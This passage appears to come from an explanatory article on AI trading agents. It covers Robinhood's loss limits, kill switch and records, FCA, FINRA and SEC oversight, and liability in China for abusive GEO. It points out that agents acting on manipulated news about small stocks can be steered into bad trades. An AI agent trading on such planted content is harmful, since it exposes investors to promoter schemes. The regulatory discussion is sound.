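Robinhood limits an agent's possible losses more than it controls what the agent reads. Besides the dedicated account, it lets customers disable the agent immediately. Robinhood also says its support team can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. That record might help an investigator, but the customer would already have made the trade.

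Robinhood says it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents, and it makes customers responsible for the agents' trades. Yet its support page includes a sample request for an agent to use news and industry reports to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, whose stocks are the kind that promoters prefer.

### Who is responsible

In the UK, the FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. An investor could therefore ask both kinds of tool which battery maker to buy and get similar answers but very different protection. In the FCA's July 2026 survey of young investors, 32% wrongly thought they could get compensation from the official schemes if AI advice went wrong.

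In the United States, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* creates no new rules for AI agents but reminds brokers that existing rules apply whatever technology they use. The law firm Mayer Brown's (2025) summary of FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists points for brokers to consider, including human oversight, records of agents' actions, and limits on those actions. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes strong supervision, clear limits and good records as emerging expectations, although FINRA has not formally changed its rules.

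These measures would help contain a bad trade and reconstruct it afterward, but none of them specifically requires an agent to check whether a news report is true. FINRA's rules apply to its member firms, and an outside agent may come from an AI company that is not a member. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that US lawmakers questioned the SEC about agentic trading and investor protection after Robinhood introduced its service.

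It is also unclear in China who must act. Professor Zhao Binghao told Caixin that laws written for traditional media do not clearly settle who is liable for abusive GEO, and recommended that the parties involved share responsibility. Making AI platforms partly liable would give them a stronger financial reason to check their sources, but also a reason to stop answering questions about small companies.
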